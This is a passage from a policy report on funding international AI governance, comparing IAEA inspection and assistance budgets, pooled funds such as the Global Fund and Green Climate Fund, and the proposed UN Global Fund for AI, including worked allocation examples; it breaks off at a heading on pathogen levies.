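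In *Strengthening the WHO in the pandemic era*, M'ikanatha and Welliver propose much tighter limits for the WHO, capping each donor at 3 per cent of the organisation's total financing, or 1 per cent for earmarked gifts. With a budget of about $2.1 billion a year, the caps would be $63 million and $21 million. China's pledge exceeds even the higher cap by $37 million a year, which the WHO would have to forgo just when it most needs money. They would replace lost donations with much higher dues, which they argue would still be small compared with most countries' military spending. That is true, but governments have rarely been willing to raise dues.

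A list of permitted restrictions could cost the body nothing if a donor accepts it, or the whole gift if the donor withdraws. If the $20 million donor insisted on computing time from its own country's companies, and they charged 25 per cent more than others, the gift would buy only $16 million worth of computing at normal prices. Judged on money alone, the body should refuse the condition only if it is at least 80 per cent confident that the donor will drop it and still give the money. Otherwise the universities would probably be better off with the overpriced computing. This calculation leaves out lock-in, which could easily make refusal the better choice.

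Losing credibility does more harm to a body that inspects or tests AI systems than losing donations. If it takes most of its money from one government, it may find that nobody else believes its results. A cap on contributions that costs a training programme $10 million means fewer courses. It would make sense to apply strict limits to testing and standards, and looser ones to courses and computing time.

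Disclosure would probably be the least burdensome remedy. The WHO publishes what each donor gave but not the conditions attached, so outsiders cannot tell whether its standard-setting projects have several donors or just one. Publishing the conditions would embarrass some donors, and others might move their demands into private conversations. Daugirdas also warns that organisations compete for donations and could relax their rules to attract them. This risk applies to AI, since a donor who dislikes the UN's conditions could give the same computing credits to WAICO or directly to a government.

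## Safety inspection and technical assistance paid from separate budgets

An AI body could keep donors from influencing its inspections by funding inspections from dues and using donations for its other work. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which polices nuclear technology and also helps countries use it, works roughly like this. Compulsory dues cover most of the cost of inspection, while most assistance projects depend on members' voluntary contributions. No existing organisation is a closer model for a body that would inspect AI developers and help poorer countries get access to AI.

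### The nuclear bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, recognises the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear-armed states. All other parties promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept IAEA inspections of their nuclear material. In return, they keep the right to civilian nuclear technology, and countries that have the technology promise to help others develop it. The five nuclear-armed states also promise to negotiate towards disarmament.

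The treaty does not set an amount of help. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined it, but they can ask the IAEA for assistance because they belong to the agency. Recipients must promise to use the help peacefully, but accepting the treaty's inspections is not a formal condition for receiving it.

The two jobs also benefit different people. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025) describes a public good as something that is available to all and that people can use without leaving less for others. Inspection is close to a public good. If it deters a country from building a bomb, all the neighbours are safer, including those that paid nothing. Each government is therefore tempted to let others pay, which is a good reason to make payment compulsory. A radiotherapy machine in Zambia, by contrast, mainly helps patients there. This difference may be why rich members accept compulsory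 dues for inspection but have kept most assistance voluntary.

### Two streams of money

The figures below come from the IAEA's plans for this year and next, *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025). They cover operating costs but not major equipment or buildings.

| Work in 2026 | Regular budget | Other money |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | €171.4 million | €40.2 million sought |
| Assistance projects | None | €129.1 million expected |
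| Managing assistance | €31.1 million | €3.0 million sought |
| Protecting nuclear material from theft and sabotage | €7.3 million | €43.0 million sought |

Inspection takes 39 per cent of the IAEA's €436.1 million operating budget. However, inspection and assistance are not funded entirely separately. The IAEA still needs donations for some of its inspection work, and it relies heavily on them to protect nuclear material from theft. The regular budget also supports laboratories in Austria and Monaco that develop techniques for assistance projects.

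Most of the money for assistance projects comes from the Technical Cooperation Fund. The IAEA's board recommends a yearly target for the fund, and the General Conference of all members adopts it, as it did in *Technical Cooperation Fund Allocation for 2025* (2024). The target was €98 million for 2025, and the board recommended the same amount for 2026 and 2027. Each member has a suggested share but may pay less or nothing. In 2024, when the target was €96 million, the shares ranged from €960 for Liberia to €24 million for the United States. For projects in 2026, the IAEA expects €92.1 million from the fund, €35 million from separate donations and €2 million from the recipient countries.

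IAEA dues follow an adjusted version of the UN scale. Under a further rule called shielding, some members, mostly poorer countries, pay less than their normal share of inspection costs, and richer members make up the difference.

Shielding matters most to larger developing countries. A country whose normal share is 0.2 per cent would owe about €343,000 a year towards inspection, and shielding that halved this would save it about €171,000. A very poor country with a share of 0.001 per cent would owe only about €1,700, and halving that would save it less than the cost of sending one delegate to a meeting.

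### Why assistance is less certain

Members paid between 92.4 and 98.7 per cent of the voluntary target each year from 2015 to 2024, according to the IAEA's *Technical Cooperation Report for 2024* (2025). The G-77 (2026), the bloc of developing countries, noted at a board meeting in June that members had paid 99.6 per cent of the 2025 target by the end of that year.

Compulsory dues did worse. In May 2026, IAEA members still owed €124.2 million, more than a quarter of their dues for 2025, according to the EU (2026). A month later the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, said it could cover its operations only until mid-August, and the EU observed that more than half of the members had not yet paid. Carlson and Tilemann (2026), of the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, blame late payment by the richest members. The United States and China, which must together pay 45 per cent of the annual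 budget, have both increasingly paid late. The IAEA's cash reserve of €15.2 million would last less than two weeks.

One reason for the fund's high payment rate is that some governments treat payment as an obligation. Canada's foreign ministry, Global Affairs Canada, lists its C$3.93 million payment for 2026 as a "voluntary assessed contribution" that fulfils the country's financial obligations. Another reason is that members choose the target and can set it at a level they are willing to pay, so a payment rate of 99.6 per cent doesn't show that the fund has enough money.

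Payment rates also varied widely between members. In 2024, 111 of the 177 members paid their full share or more, 16 paid part of it and 50 paid nothing. Cameroon paid more than five times its share. By the end of the year, Spain had paid none of its €2 million share, an amount equal to about two-fifths of the fund's total shortfall.

Assistance is less certain mainly because members don't have to pay for it. Unlike unpaid dues, a missed contribution to the fund creates no debt. The United States supplied 26 per cent of the payments in 2024 and could stop paying. Pledges also arrive late. By 13 September 2024, only 33 members had pledged money for 2025, covering 6.92 per cent of the target, according to the IAEA's *关于 2025 年技术合作资金认捐情况的报告* (2024). Most of the money eventually came, but a hospital planning to hire radiographers in January could not have been sure it would.

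Donations outside the fund are more volatile, and their share of the programme's resources rose from 15 per cent in 2015 to 25 per cent in 2024. The G-77 reported that new donations of this kind fell in 2025, and argued that they "cannot be a reliable source of funding". The IAEA reported that, across the agency, voluntary contributions of money fell by 11.4 per cent in 2024, while revenue from dues rose by 2 per cent.

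Separate budgets don't fully protect assistance from a shortage of dues. The regular budget pays the staff who plan projects and buy equipment, so a cash shortage in Vienna can delay a clinic project even when the assistance fund has the money for it.

### Linking the two in budget talks

Developing countries have long used the regular budget as leverage to get more assistance. The IAEA's board usually decides budgets by consensus, so a large bloc can delay an increase in inspection funding until it gets something for development. In 2003, for example, members agreed to a package that raised both the regular budget and the assistance target.

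The G-77 still makes this link. In June 2026 it called the transfer of nuclear technology to developing countries the agency's main statutory function. It complained that the number of recipients had grown faster than the resources to help them, and contrasted the fund with the money available for "non-promotional" work, which includes inspection. It also asked for more staff and money to manage assistance, and this increase would be funded mainly from dues.

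This leverage can keep one budget from growing faster than the other, but it cannot make either grow. IAEA officials originally proposed raising the regular budget for 2026 and 2027 by 3.8 per cent a year to keep up with prices. Members refused and left both the regular budget and the assistance target at their 2025 levels. Inflation will therefore reduce the real value of funding for both inspectors and aid recipients.

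### What nuclear assistance buys

The IAEA reported in June 2025 that its assistance had reached 151 countries and territories, including 36 of the least developed countries. The programme had €135.4 million available in 2024, an average of about €900,000 per recipient. That can pay for training and some equipment, but not a power station.

Most of the money has little to do with nuclear power. Of the €129.1 million expected for 2026, the IAEA plans to spend €35.2 million on human health, especially cancer care, and €17.6 million on food and agriculture. It plans to spend €6.9 million on nuclear power and €3.1 million on the nuclear fuel cycle and radioactive waste.

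The effects are harder to establish than the spending. The IAEA's statistics on results mostly count outputs, such as experts sent and people trained, which cannot show whether cancer patients live longer. The agency has begun trying knowledge tests and follow-up surveys of trainees. The EU, whose members and Commission gave more than €26 million in 2025, has noted the agency's efforts to improve its project evaluations, partly by using verifiable indicators of results.

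#### Does assistance help countries build weapons?

In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow used statistical models to study whether IAEA assistance was linked to the pursuit of nuclear weapons, its most serious possible side effect. Countries that received more help related to the nuclear fuel cycle, which runs from uranium mining to the handling of spent fuel, were more likely to have a weapons programme. Some of the skills and equipment involved are useful for both civilian and weapons work.

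This does not prove that the assistance caused the weapons programmes. A government that already wants a bomb has reason to ask for help with the fuel cycle, and statistical controls can only partly account for secret intentions. Few countries have pursued nuclear weapons, so a handful of cases can strongly affect the results.

Nicholas Miller reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017). He found that countries with nuclear energy programmes had not been significantly more likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Such programmes attract attention from foreign intelligence agencies and give a country more to lose from sanctions. But Miller studied energy programmes in general, so his finding doesn't rule out a real danger from particular kinds of help.

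The evidence supports caution about fuel-cycle assistance but gives little reason to restrict assistance with cancer care or pest control. Fuel-cycle and waste projects make up only 2.4 per cent of the assistance planned for 2026, so the IAEA could screen them very strictly with little effect on the rest of the programme.

### How AI differs from nuclear technology

An AI body would find it much harder than the IAEA does to separate dangerous help from harmless help. A radiotherapy machine cannot enrich uranium, but a general-purpose AI model has both peaceful and dangerous uses. Ho and colleagues regard this as a main obstacle to their proposed Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership that would spread access to advanced systems. Demand would also be far greater because nearly every ministry in a poor country could use AI, and a programme the size of the IAEA's would soon run out of money.

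AI models are also easy to copy. Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium and seal its containers to check whether any has been taken. A similar check wouldn't detect the theft of a model, because a thief who copies its weights leaves the original in place. Inspectors could count the chips in large data centres, but they might miss a stolen model running elsewhere, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one.

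Private companies build frontier AI and decide who may use it, so governments that promised access in a treaty would have to buy it or compel their companies to provide it. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, many of the same countries accept inspections and receive help, so the help can be a reward for compliance. But most of the AI developers that need inspecting are American or Chinese, while the countries that most need assistance are elsewhere, so denying Kenya computing time, for example, would not make a company in California safer.

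For these reasons, an offer of AI access is probably a weaker incentive than nuclear assistance was. It could still persuade countries to turn away unlicensed developers or protect the models they host. But it would have little influence on frontier companies, which need customers more than aid. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* suggests a more suitable incentive for them, which is to make market access depend on compliance with global safety standards.

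### Three ways to fund inspection and access

Suppose an AI body spends $60 million a year on inspection and $40 million on access for poorer countries. After a serious accident, its members want to spend $90 million on inspection. That same year, donors cut their access contributions to $30 million.

| Design | Inspection | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Separate budgets | $90 million | $30 million |
| Fixed ratio of three to two, with the same total | $72 million | $48 million |
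| Access conditional on safety compliance | $90 million | $30 million, for countries that comply |

#### Separate budgets

With separate budgets, the body can respond to the accident without waiting for a deal on aid. Donors to the access programme also have less influence over inspectors. But poorer countries lose a quarter of their programme just as the body gives more attention to safety.

Ho and colleagues would go further than the IAEA by assigning inspection and assistance to different organisations. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes AI development funds run through the UN, the World Bank and regional development banks, which could also keep aid money separate from inspection money. But if developing countries had no role in approving the inspection budget, they would lack the leverage that the G-77 has at the IAEA.

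#### A fixed ratio

A fixed ratio would protect access much better. In the example, poorer countries would receive $18 million more than with separate budgets, but inspectors would have $18 million less than members thought necessary after the accident. Members could pay for both assistance and inspection in full only by raising the total to $150 million.

The ratio would also have to apply to dues. If access still depended on donations, the donors' $30 million would limit inspection to $45 million, half of what members wanted. A government that disliked being inspected could then reduce the inspection budget by cancelling a donation for training.

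Members would also argue about what to count as assistance. In 2026 the IAEA expects to spend 54 cents from its assistance fund for every euro of regular budget that goes to inspection. The figure rises to 75 cents if all money for assistance projects is counted, and to 93 cents if the cost of managing them is added. A rule requiring one euro of assistance for every euro of inspection could therefore mean nearly doubling assistance spending or raising it by less than a tenth, depending on the definition.

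There is no particular reason to expect the needs for inspection and access to grow at the same rate. A minimum budget for access, paid from dues and adjusted for inflation, would give poorer countries much of the protection they would get from linking the two budgets, without restricting inspectors in an emergency.

#### Conditional access

The third design makes access a reward for safety. *Sharing the AI Windfall* argues that the US government could attract countries into a coalition on safe AI development by offering them money or monitored access to advanced models. Monitored access works well here because the supplier can watch for misuse and end the service if it finds any.

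*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), a University of Oxford paper, treats access and safety as parts of one policy. It defines benefit-sharing as fair access to AI's opportunities and gains "under conditions of safety". The framework has three pillars: redistributing economic gains, transferring technology and building capacity, and preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. The paper also considers what developing countries need before they can use AI well.

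Some of the practical measures appear in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025), a companion piece written before India's AI summit in February 2026. It proposes shared public infrastructure with computing credits, datasets in many languages and models that need few resources to run. It also suggests licences with safeguards, and that developing countries should lead a review of the benefits and harms of AI systems already in use there.

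These measures would limit the danger partly by choosing what to share. The companion piece proposes that governments commit to open-weight models, which nobody can recall after release. Releasing a model with dangerous capabilities this way would be reckless, but it makes sense for a small model that translates Hausa or identifies crop diseases. The shared infrastructure could offer such models to everyone, and the body could allow only monitored access to more powerful systems.

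Making all assistance conditional on meeting the safety requirements would probably harm the wrong countries. In the example, suppose 60 countries are eligible for the $30 million and 20 fail the requirements. The other 40 would receive an average of $750,000 each instead of $500,000. Many of the 20 might have failed because they had no trained regulators, and they would lose the courses that could train some. The body should therefore offer help with compliance to every member, including those that have not passed an inspection.

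Developing countries would also resist. The G-77 rejects "any form of conditionality" on IAEA assistance, and insists that assistance should not depend even on the security of nuclear material. This position is easier to defend for cancer care than for a powerful AI model, which criminals could steal or misuse if security were weak. Dennis and colleagues warn that sharing access requires careful governance to prevent malicious use.

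But users would also depend on whoever could end the service, and Wiaterek and Snoeij warn against access schemes that rely on American or Chinese control. An international body could reduce this risk by publishing its conditions, giving notice before it ends a service and hearing appeals. It would still need the supplier's cooperation, and the supplier's home government could overrule both with an export ban.

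Conditions on assistance are easiest to justify when they address a danger from the specific technology being offered. For example, a laboratory could be required to verify its users and record what they do before it gets access to a powerful biology model. But a farming ministry should not have to wait for a crop-disease model until its government agrees to data-centre inspections.

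## Pooled funds: who pays in, who votes and who receives

An AI body that separates assistance from inspection still has to raise money for assistance and decide which countries receive it. Organisations that help poor countries with health or climate change often do this through a pooled fund with a shared board. In principle, this prevents any single donor from picking the recipients. The UN has proposed a fund of this kind for AI, with a target of $3 billion, but by early December 2026 there was no public sign of a pledge.

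### From a pledge to a finished project

The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria is one of the models for the proposed AI fund. Every three years it holds a replenishment, at which governments, foundations and companies pledge money. National parliaments must then approve the payments, often year by year. The Global Fund's staff divide the money they expect among eligible countries by a formula that favours those with more disease and lower incomes. In each country, a committee of officials, charities and patients' groups writes a proposal. Independent experts review it, the board approves a grant, and a ministry or charity does the work. Later payments depend partly on results, which donors also look at before the next replenishment.

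Donors can pay much less than they pledge. The United States promised the Green Climate Fund $6 billion in two rounds and paid $2 billion before the Trump administration cancelled the rest in 2025. That same year, the Global Fund cut $1.43 billion from grants already under way because it doubted that donors would pay everything they had pledged. In November 2025, donors pledged it another $11.34 billion, against a target of $18 billion. Recipients bear most of the risk of unpaid pledges, since a clinic may already have hired nurses when a donor cancels its pledge.

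### Who can pass a decision and who can block it

The main pooled funds differ in how they divide power between donors and recipients. The World Bank gives countries votes mostly according to the shares they hold. The Global Environment Facility (GEF), which pays for environmental projects, counts both countries and contributions in its votes. The Green Climate Fund gives rich and developing countries the same number of seats. So does the Multilateral Fund of the Montreal Protocol, which helps developing countries stop using chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

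| Fund | Who sits on the board | What a contested decision needs |
|---|---|---|
| World Bank, main lending arm | 25 directors, who cast their countries' votes | More than half of the votes, of which the United States has almost 16 per cent |
| GEF | 16 members from developing countries, 14 from developed ones, 2 from former communist states | 60 per cent of member countries, and also countries that gave 60 per cent of the money |
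| Green Climate Fund | 12 from developed and 12 from developing countries | At least four-fifths of those voting |
| Multilateral Fund | 7 from developed and 7 from developing countries | Two-thirds of those voting, including a majority of each group |
| Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria | 10 from the donor side and 10 from the recipient side, including charities and patients | Two-thirds of each side |

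Suppose the donors to an AI fund want to buy access to commercial models, while the recipients want data centres. If votes were proportional to contributions, the donors would win. Under the other four rules, each side would need some support from the other to win. Even under the GEF's rule, a few large donors can veto a decision if together they have given more than 40 per cent of the money.

Equal seats for donors and recipients give recipients a veto, but not control. A veto is less useful to the side that needs the money sooner. In July 2018 the Green Climate Fund's board, which then had to decide everything by consensus, failed to approve any of 11 projects worth about $1 billion. It adopted a voting rule the following year. Under any voting rule, donors who dislike a board's decisions can give less at the next replenishment.

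The Multilateral Fund limits these disputes by defining in advance what it will pay for. Developed countries contribute according to the UN scale, and the fund covers the agreed extra costs of complying with the treaty. If a refrigerator factory needs a new production line, and a conventional one costs $2 million while an ozone-safe one costs $2.6 million, the fund pays the $600,000 difference. The factory's owner pays the $2 million it would have spent anyway.

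An AI fund could use this method to cover the extra cost of meeting safety rules. If a hospital's AI system costs $1 million and the required testing adds $200,000, the fund would pay the $200,000. The method is much less useful for capacity-building, because a country with no data centre has no baseline from which to measure the extra cost. The whole cost would count as extra, and members would have to argue about how much capacity the country needs.

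### Influence outside the boardroom vote

Votes explain only part of who gets money. *Development Aid and International Politics* (Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland, 2009) compared 157 countries between 1970 and 2004. Countries received more World Bank projects while they held a temporary seat on the UN Security Council, even after accounting for economic and political conditions, but their loans were no larger on average.

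A seat on the Security Council carries no votes at the World Bank, so the most likely reason the Bank favoured temporary Council members is that its large shareholders wanted their support on the Council. *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (Kuziemko and Werker, 2006) found a similar pattern in other aid. When a country joined the Council, its American aid rose by 59 per cent and its UN aid by 8 per cent. The increases were largest in years when the Council dealt with major crises, as one would expect if donors were buying votes.

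Board seats also seem to help countries get more money. Kaja and Werker (2010), in *Corporate Governance at the World Bank and the Dilemma of Global Governance*, found that developing countries on the Bank's board received about twice as much from its main lending arm as others did, or $60 million more on average. They thought boardroom culture was a more likely cause than voting power, since a single developing country has few votes.

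Political favours do not necessarily produce bad projects. *The Costs of Favoritism* (Dreher, Klasen and colleagues, 2013) found that World Bank projects in Security Council members were generally no more likely than others to receive a poor rating, except in members with high short-term debt. But the favours leave less money for countries without a useful seat.

This is a good argument for an AI fund to divide its money by a published formula instead of leaving each grant to a committee. It is also a reason not to rely on equal seats to limit donors' influence. In a study of climate finance, Graham and Serdaru (2020) argue that rich states denied control through voting tend to seek it by other means, such as rules that allow earmarking.

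### The proposed Global Fund for AI

The idea came from the High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts that Guterres appointed. Its final report, the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity*, recommended a global fund in September 2024. In the Inquirer's *UN wants global AI fund to help developing nations adapt to tech*, Dame Wendy Hall, a member of the group, compared the problem with climate change, where she thought developed countries had acted but left the global South unable to do so.

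Later that month UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation. It asked the Secretary-General for "innovative voluntary financing options" that took the experts' proposal into account, which excluded compulsory dues from the start. The United Nations' *Objective 5.9*, a page on the compact's progress, marks this task as completed, but the task required only a report.

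The United Nations report *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025, A/79/966) sorts countries into five tiers of AI maturity and suggests that each tier needs a different kind of finance.

| Tier | Typical situation | Suitable finance |
|---|---|---|
| 0, "AI nascent" | No workable AI strategy; unreliable electricity and internet; very few experts | Aid, gifts from foundations and the country's own revenue |
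| 1, "AI experimenters" | Basic computers in universities or ministries; first trials in health or farming | Much the same as tier 0 |
| 2, "AI ready" | A national data centre or similar; new AI companies | Development banks, with some private money |
| 3, "AI-enabled" | Wide use of AI; stable power; skilled workers | A growing share of private money |
| 4, "AI developers" | Companies that train large models | Private investors and lenders |

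The fund would start with tier 0 and, where appropriate, tier 1. Its goal is a "minimum irreducible" capacity in every country, which includes some compute, data, trained people and models, a national strategy, and a part in international cooperation. In 2024, 59 per cent of UN members and 84 per cent of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy.

A/79/966 describes the financing gap by showing which countries other funds might miss, but doesn't estimate its size in dollars. The UN counts 92 members as vulnerable because they are least developed, landlocked or small island states. An African summit in early 2025 resolved to create a $60 billion AI fund, but even if that fund reached all of Africa, 48 vulnerable countries elsewhere might get nothing from the recent funding announcements. Several of those announcements also had no clear source of money.

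The report suggests starting with $1 billion to $3 billion to help a group of countries move from tier 0 to tier 1 in two to four years. It does not explain the basis for this range.

The proposed rules on control are equally loose. A steering committee including donors, UN bodies and representatives of recipients would guide decisions, with advice from independent technical panels. The report does not specify how many seats each side would have or what majority a decision would need. Contributions and decisions would be public, but the fund would report its spending only as a total. Outsiders would need a breakdown by country and supplier to judge who had benefited.

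### Ways to fill the fund and spend the money

Governments and foundations would provide most of the money, but aid budgets are shrinking, so the United Nations report suggests other sources. Technology platforms could donate between 0.01 and 0.05 per cent of the value of certain transactions. Raising $3 billion would require $6 trillion of transactions at the higher rate and $30 trillion at the lower rate. Cryptocurrency exchanges could make similar donations. Unlike a levy, both schemes depend on companies choosing to donate. Development banks could also lend alongside the fund's grants. The loans would help pay for larger projects but leave recipients with debts.

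Another option is to let the fund spend future donations early, as Gavi does with vaccine bonds. Donor governments make legally binding pledges over 10 to 20 years, the World Bank sells bonds backed by those pledges, and Gavi gets the proceeds immediately. The bonds nearly doubled Gavi's funding in their first five years.

A fund that issues bonds against donors' pledges gets money sooner but has less to spend, because it must pay interest. If donors promised an AI fund $20 million a year for 15 years and investors wanted 4 per cent interest, the fund could raise about $222 million now from pledges of $300 million. That may be worthwhile for vaccines, because children who get them early are protected for years. It makes less sense for chips, which could be obsolete ten years before donors finished paying for them. A/79/966 recommends such bonds for data centres, but they would suit buildings,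 power lines and university courses better.

Creditors could also cancel a country's debt if the country spent an equivalent sum on AI. A government that saves $50 million in repayments but must spend $50 million on AI has no more money for anything else, so the swap would not give it the immediate relief the report expects. If the government would otherwise have defaulted, the swap leaves it worse off. The swap helps most when the creditor cancels more than it asks the country to spend, or when the country would have made the same AI investments anyway.

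The fund could also use grants to reduce the risk of investing in local AI companies, or an international body could buy local banks' AI loans and resell them to investors. According to the report, both options would probably work only in countries that already have the minimum capacity.

The report considers both ordinary grants and grants that depend on results. Results-based grants discourage waste, but a tier 0 country may need the money before it can produce any results. The fund could pay for the first staff and equipment in advance and make only later instalments depend on progress.

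The report also proposes two services that would need much less money. One is a platform where funders would share their plans every quarter, agree on common measures and look for gaps. The other would match offers of computing time or training with countries that could use them. The report supports the case for training with a German programme for officials, in which over 87 per cent of graduates "implemented national AI strategies within 18 months". This figure is hard to interpret because carrying out a national strategy takes a whole government, and some of those governments might have done so without the course.

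### What donors have promised so far

In February 2026, Guterres told a summit in New Delhi that the target was $3 billion, the top of the report's range, UN India reported. According to the UN text of his remarks, he called this less than 1 per cent of a single technology company's annual revenue. That is true only of the very few companies with annual revenue above $300 billion.

In July, Guterres said he would soon present recommendations for the fund, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026). On 23 November, a UN news report carried by allAfrica still described the fund as his proposal. There was no public sign of a board or of a General Assembly decision to create the fund. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to decide how hard to push for it.

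The United States is unlikely to contribute. In September its representative, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). If donors split the $3 billion according to the UN scale of assessments, the American share would be $660 million.

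The UN already has a pooled fund for digital work. The Digital Cooperation Fund's *An Open, Free and Secure Digital Future for All* (2025) lists five participating organisations, all part of the UN, including UNDP and the technology envoy's office. The envoy's office raised $5.27 million in gifts in almost four years, less than 0.2 per cent of the new target. A/79/966 criticises existing UN funds for having little expertise in AI and not always giving money directly to governments.

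Current AI, a foundation launched at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, started much faster. Governments, foundations and companies, including France, Google and Salesforce, initially committed $400 million, and it aims to raise $2.5 billion over five years. It aims to support AI in the public interest, for example through open datasets and tools. Poor countries may benefit from these, but Current AI does not promise each of them a minimum capacity.

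A single donor can move even faster because it does not need 193 governments to agree on how to spend its money. In September 2026 the Gates Foundation pledged $1 billion over two years, a third of the UN's target, to train models in local languages and to improve health, education and farming with AI (Pollard, 2026, *Gates Foundation warns AI could widen inequality*). But countries that the foundation leaves out have no vote on how it spends the money.

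These examples suggest that donors are willing to pay for AI in poorer countries but prefer to keep control of the money. The UN would probably find it easier to raise a few hundred million dollars for a first group of countries, and ask for more once it had results, than to raise $3 billion at once.

### Dividing $3 billion among 92 countries

Suppose the UN raised the full $3 billion and all 92 vulnerable countries were eligible. Together they have about 1.4 billion people, of whom roughly 40 per cent use the internet. The fund could give every country the same amount, give the same amount per person, or give more to countries that are readier to use the money. In this example, the readiness rule divides the money in proportion to each country's number of internet users.

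| Country | Equal shares | By population | By readiness | $10 million each, the rest by population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia (132 million people, 20% online) | $33 million | $283 million | $141 million | $206 million |
| Chad (20 million, 13% online) | $33 million | $43 million | $14 million | $40 million |
| Kazakhstan (20 million, 93% online) | $33 million | $43 million | $100 million | $40 million |
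| Barbados (280,000, 80% online) | $33 million | $0.6 million | $1.2 million | $10.4 million |
| Tuvalu (10,000, most online) | $33 million | $0.02 million | Under $0.1 million | $10 million |

Equal shares favour very small states. Tuvalu would get more than $3,000 per person and Ethiopia 25 cents. Countries with fewer than about 15 million people get more from equal shares than from a division by population, and they make up nearly three-quarters of the 92 countries. If each recipient had one vote on the formula, equal shares would probably win.

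A/79/966 gives some support to equal shares because it predicts that the minimum capacity will be of similar size in most countries, at least at first. This is reasonable for a national strategy or a small AI centre, since Tuvalu and Ethiopia would each need only one, but much less so for training teachers or connecting clinics, where costs rise with the number of people.

Dividing the money by population treats people equally, but Tuvalu would get about $21,000, which is not enough to employ an engineer for long. The five most populous countries would get almost two-fifths of the total.

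The readiness rule gives Kazakhstan seven times as much as Chad, although they have the same population. Donors might like this because Kazakhstan could show results sooner. But the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies' *UN Digital Cooperation Day 2026* observes that the countries with the most to gain are the least prepared, so a fund meant for them should not give them less for being unprepared.

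Readiness still matters when choosing projects. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary of a brief by the UN's scientific panel, stresses that access to AI does not guarantee benefits and that countries also need expertise and relevant data. Chad could spend its first instalment on teachers and electricity, and buy chips once it had people to use them. In 2026, Lesotho became the first country to use the UN's method for drafting a national AI strategy, and began by asking how much computing its limited energy and water could support.

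The World Bank's fund for poor countries, the International Development Association, combines a basic amount for each country with a formula. In recent rounds the formula has been roughly:

share ∝ population × rating³ × (income per person)^−0.125

The rating runs from 1 to 6 and measures the quality of a country's policies and institutions. Because the formula cubes it, a country with a rating of 4 gets 2.4 times as much as an otherwise identical one with a rating of 3. Income per person has far less effect, and a country with half as much gets only 9 per cent more funding.

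An AI fund could keep the basic amount and drop the cubed rating. In the last column of the table, every country gets $10 million, which uses $920 million, and the other $2.08 billion is shared in proportion to population. Tuvalu can then afford a small programme, and Chad gets almost as much as it would if the whole fund were shared by population. This seems the fairest of the four rules for a first round.

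The list of eligible countries also needs revising. The UN counts Singapore as a small island developing state, so the 92 eligible countries include one of the world's richest countries and most advanced users of AI. Excluding countries above tier 1 would remove Singapore and probably Kazakhstan. But countries near the cutoff would then have a reason to appear less advanced than they are, so independent experts should assign the tiers.

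### Is the fund too small, and would it duplicate others?

Three billion dollars is too little to close the AI divide. Split equally among countries over four years, it would give each about $8 million a year, which could pay for a national AI centre, scholarships and some computing time, but not for connecting a large rural population to the internet. In total, the fund would spend $750 million to $1.5 billion a year, around the bottom of Curl's range for benefit sharing.

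The United Nations report argues that a small start would help countries attract other finance, but it also says that private funding and loans are extremely hard to get in both tier 0 and tier 1. A country that reached tier 1 in four years would therefore still depend mainly on public money, yet the report suggests that the fund could be temporary. A second replenishment, or a firm promise from a development bank to take over the funding, would protect countries from losing their new engineers when the first grants ended.

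Duplication is a risk, above all in Africa. The African Development Bank and UNDP launched their AI 10 Billion Initiative in February 2026, and their officials met in October to move it towards delivery (UNDP, 2026). It will start with five countries (Whitehead, 2026, *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation*). A month later, the bank's former president, Akinwumi Adesina, proposed another African fund of $10 billion (Whitehead, 2026, *Adesina Proposes $10bn Fund to Put Africa at the Front*). Each fund may require its own application forms, experts and progress reports, and a ministry with three AI specialists could spend much of its time on paperwork.

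But countries cannot spend money that has only been announced, and many development-bank projects involve loans that the poorest countries may be unwilling to take on for AI. When calculating a country's share, the UN fund could subtract only the money that the country has already received from other AI funds. African countries would then lose nothing if the promised billions never came. If the money did come, more of the UN fund would go to the 48 vulnerable countries outside Africa. The fund could also have an existing development bank manage its money, so that it would not need to hire its own accountants.

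The objection that the fund would subsidise foreign suppliers is harder to answer. Most recipients would have to import chips and cloud services, largely from American companies. A/79/966 suggests that companies could supply cheap services as a way to reach new customers and skilled workers. A country that gets cheap computing time but loses its best engineers to the supplier in exchange may end up with less capacity than before.

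An expensive local data centre would be a poor use of aid if a foreign one could do the same work for half the price, so buying abroad is not wrong in itself. How much of the benefit stays in the country matters more. Money spent on salaries, training and local-language data mostly stays there. When it buys computing, the fund could hold open competitions and publish which companies it paid.

A pooled AI fund could also borrow a rule from the Multilateral Fund, which reduces its grants to factories in proportion to their ownership by companies from developed countries. If a foreign cloud company owned 70 per cent of a $20 million data centre, the AI fund would pay at most $6 million, the local owners' share. The company might then decide not to build, which would hurt a country with no other way to get computing. The fund should therefore apply the rule only where there is a workable alternative,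 such as a shared regional centre.

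## Levies on companies and claims on their profits

The UN's proposed AI fund depends on donations, but companies earn most of the income from frontier AI. An international body could charge those companies a levy, claim part of their profits or own some of their shares. Similar schemes exist or are planned for flu viruses, genetic data and deep-sea mining. The flu scheme aims to raise $28 million a year and mostly succeeds, while the fund for genetic data has collected $7,085 in total.

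### Flu viruses and other pathogens

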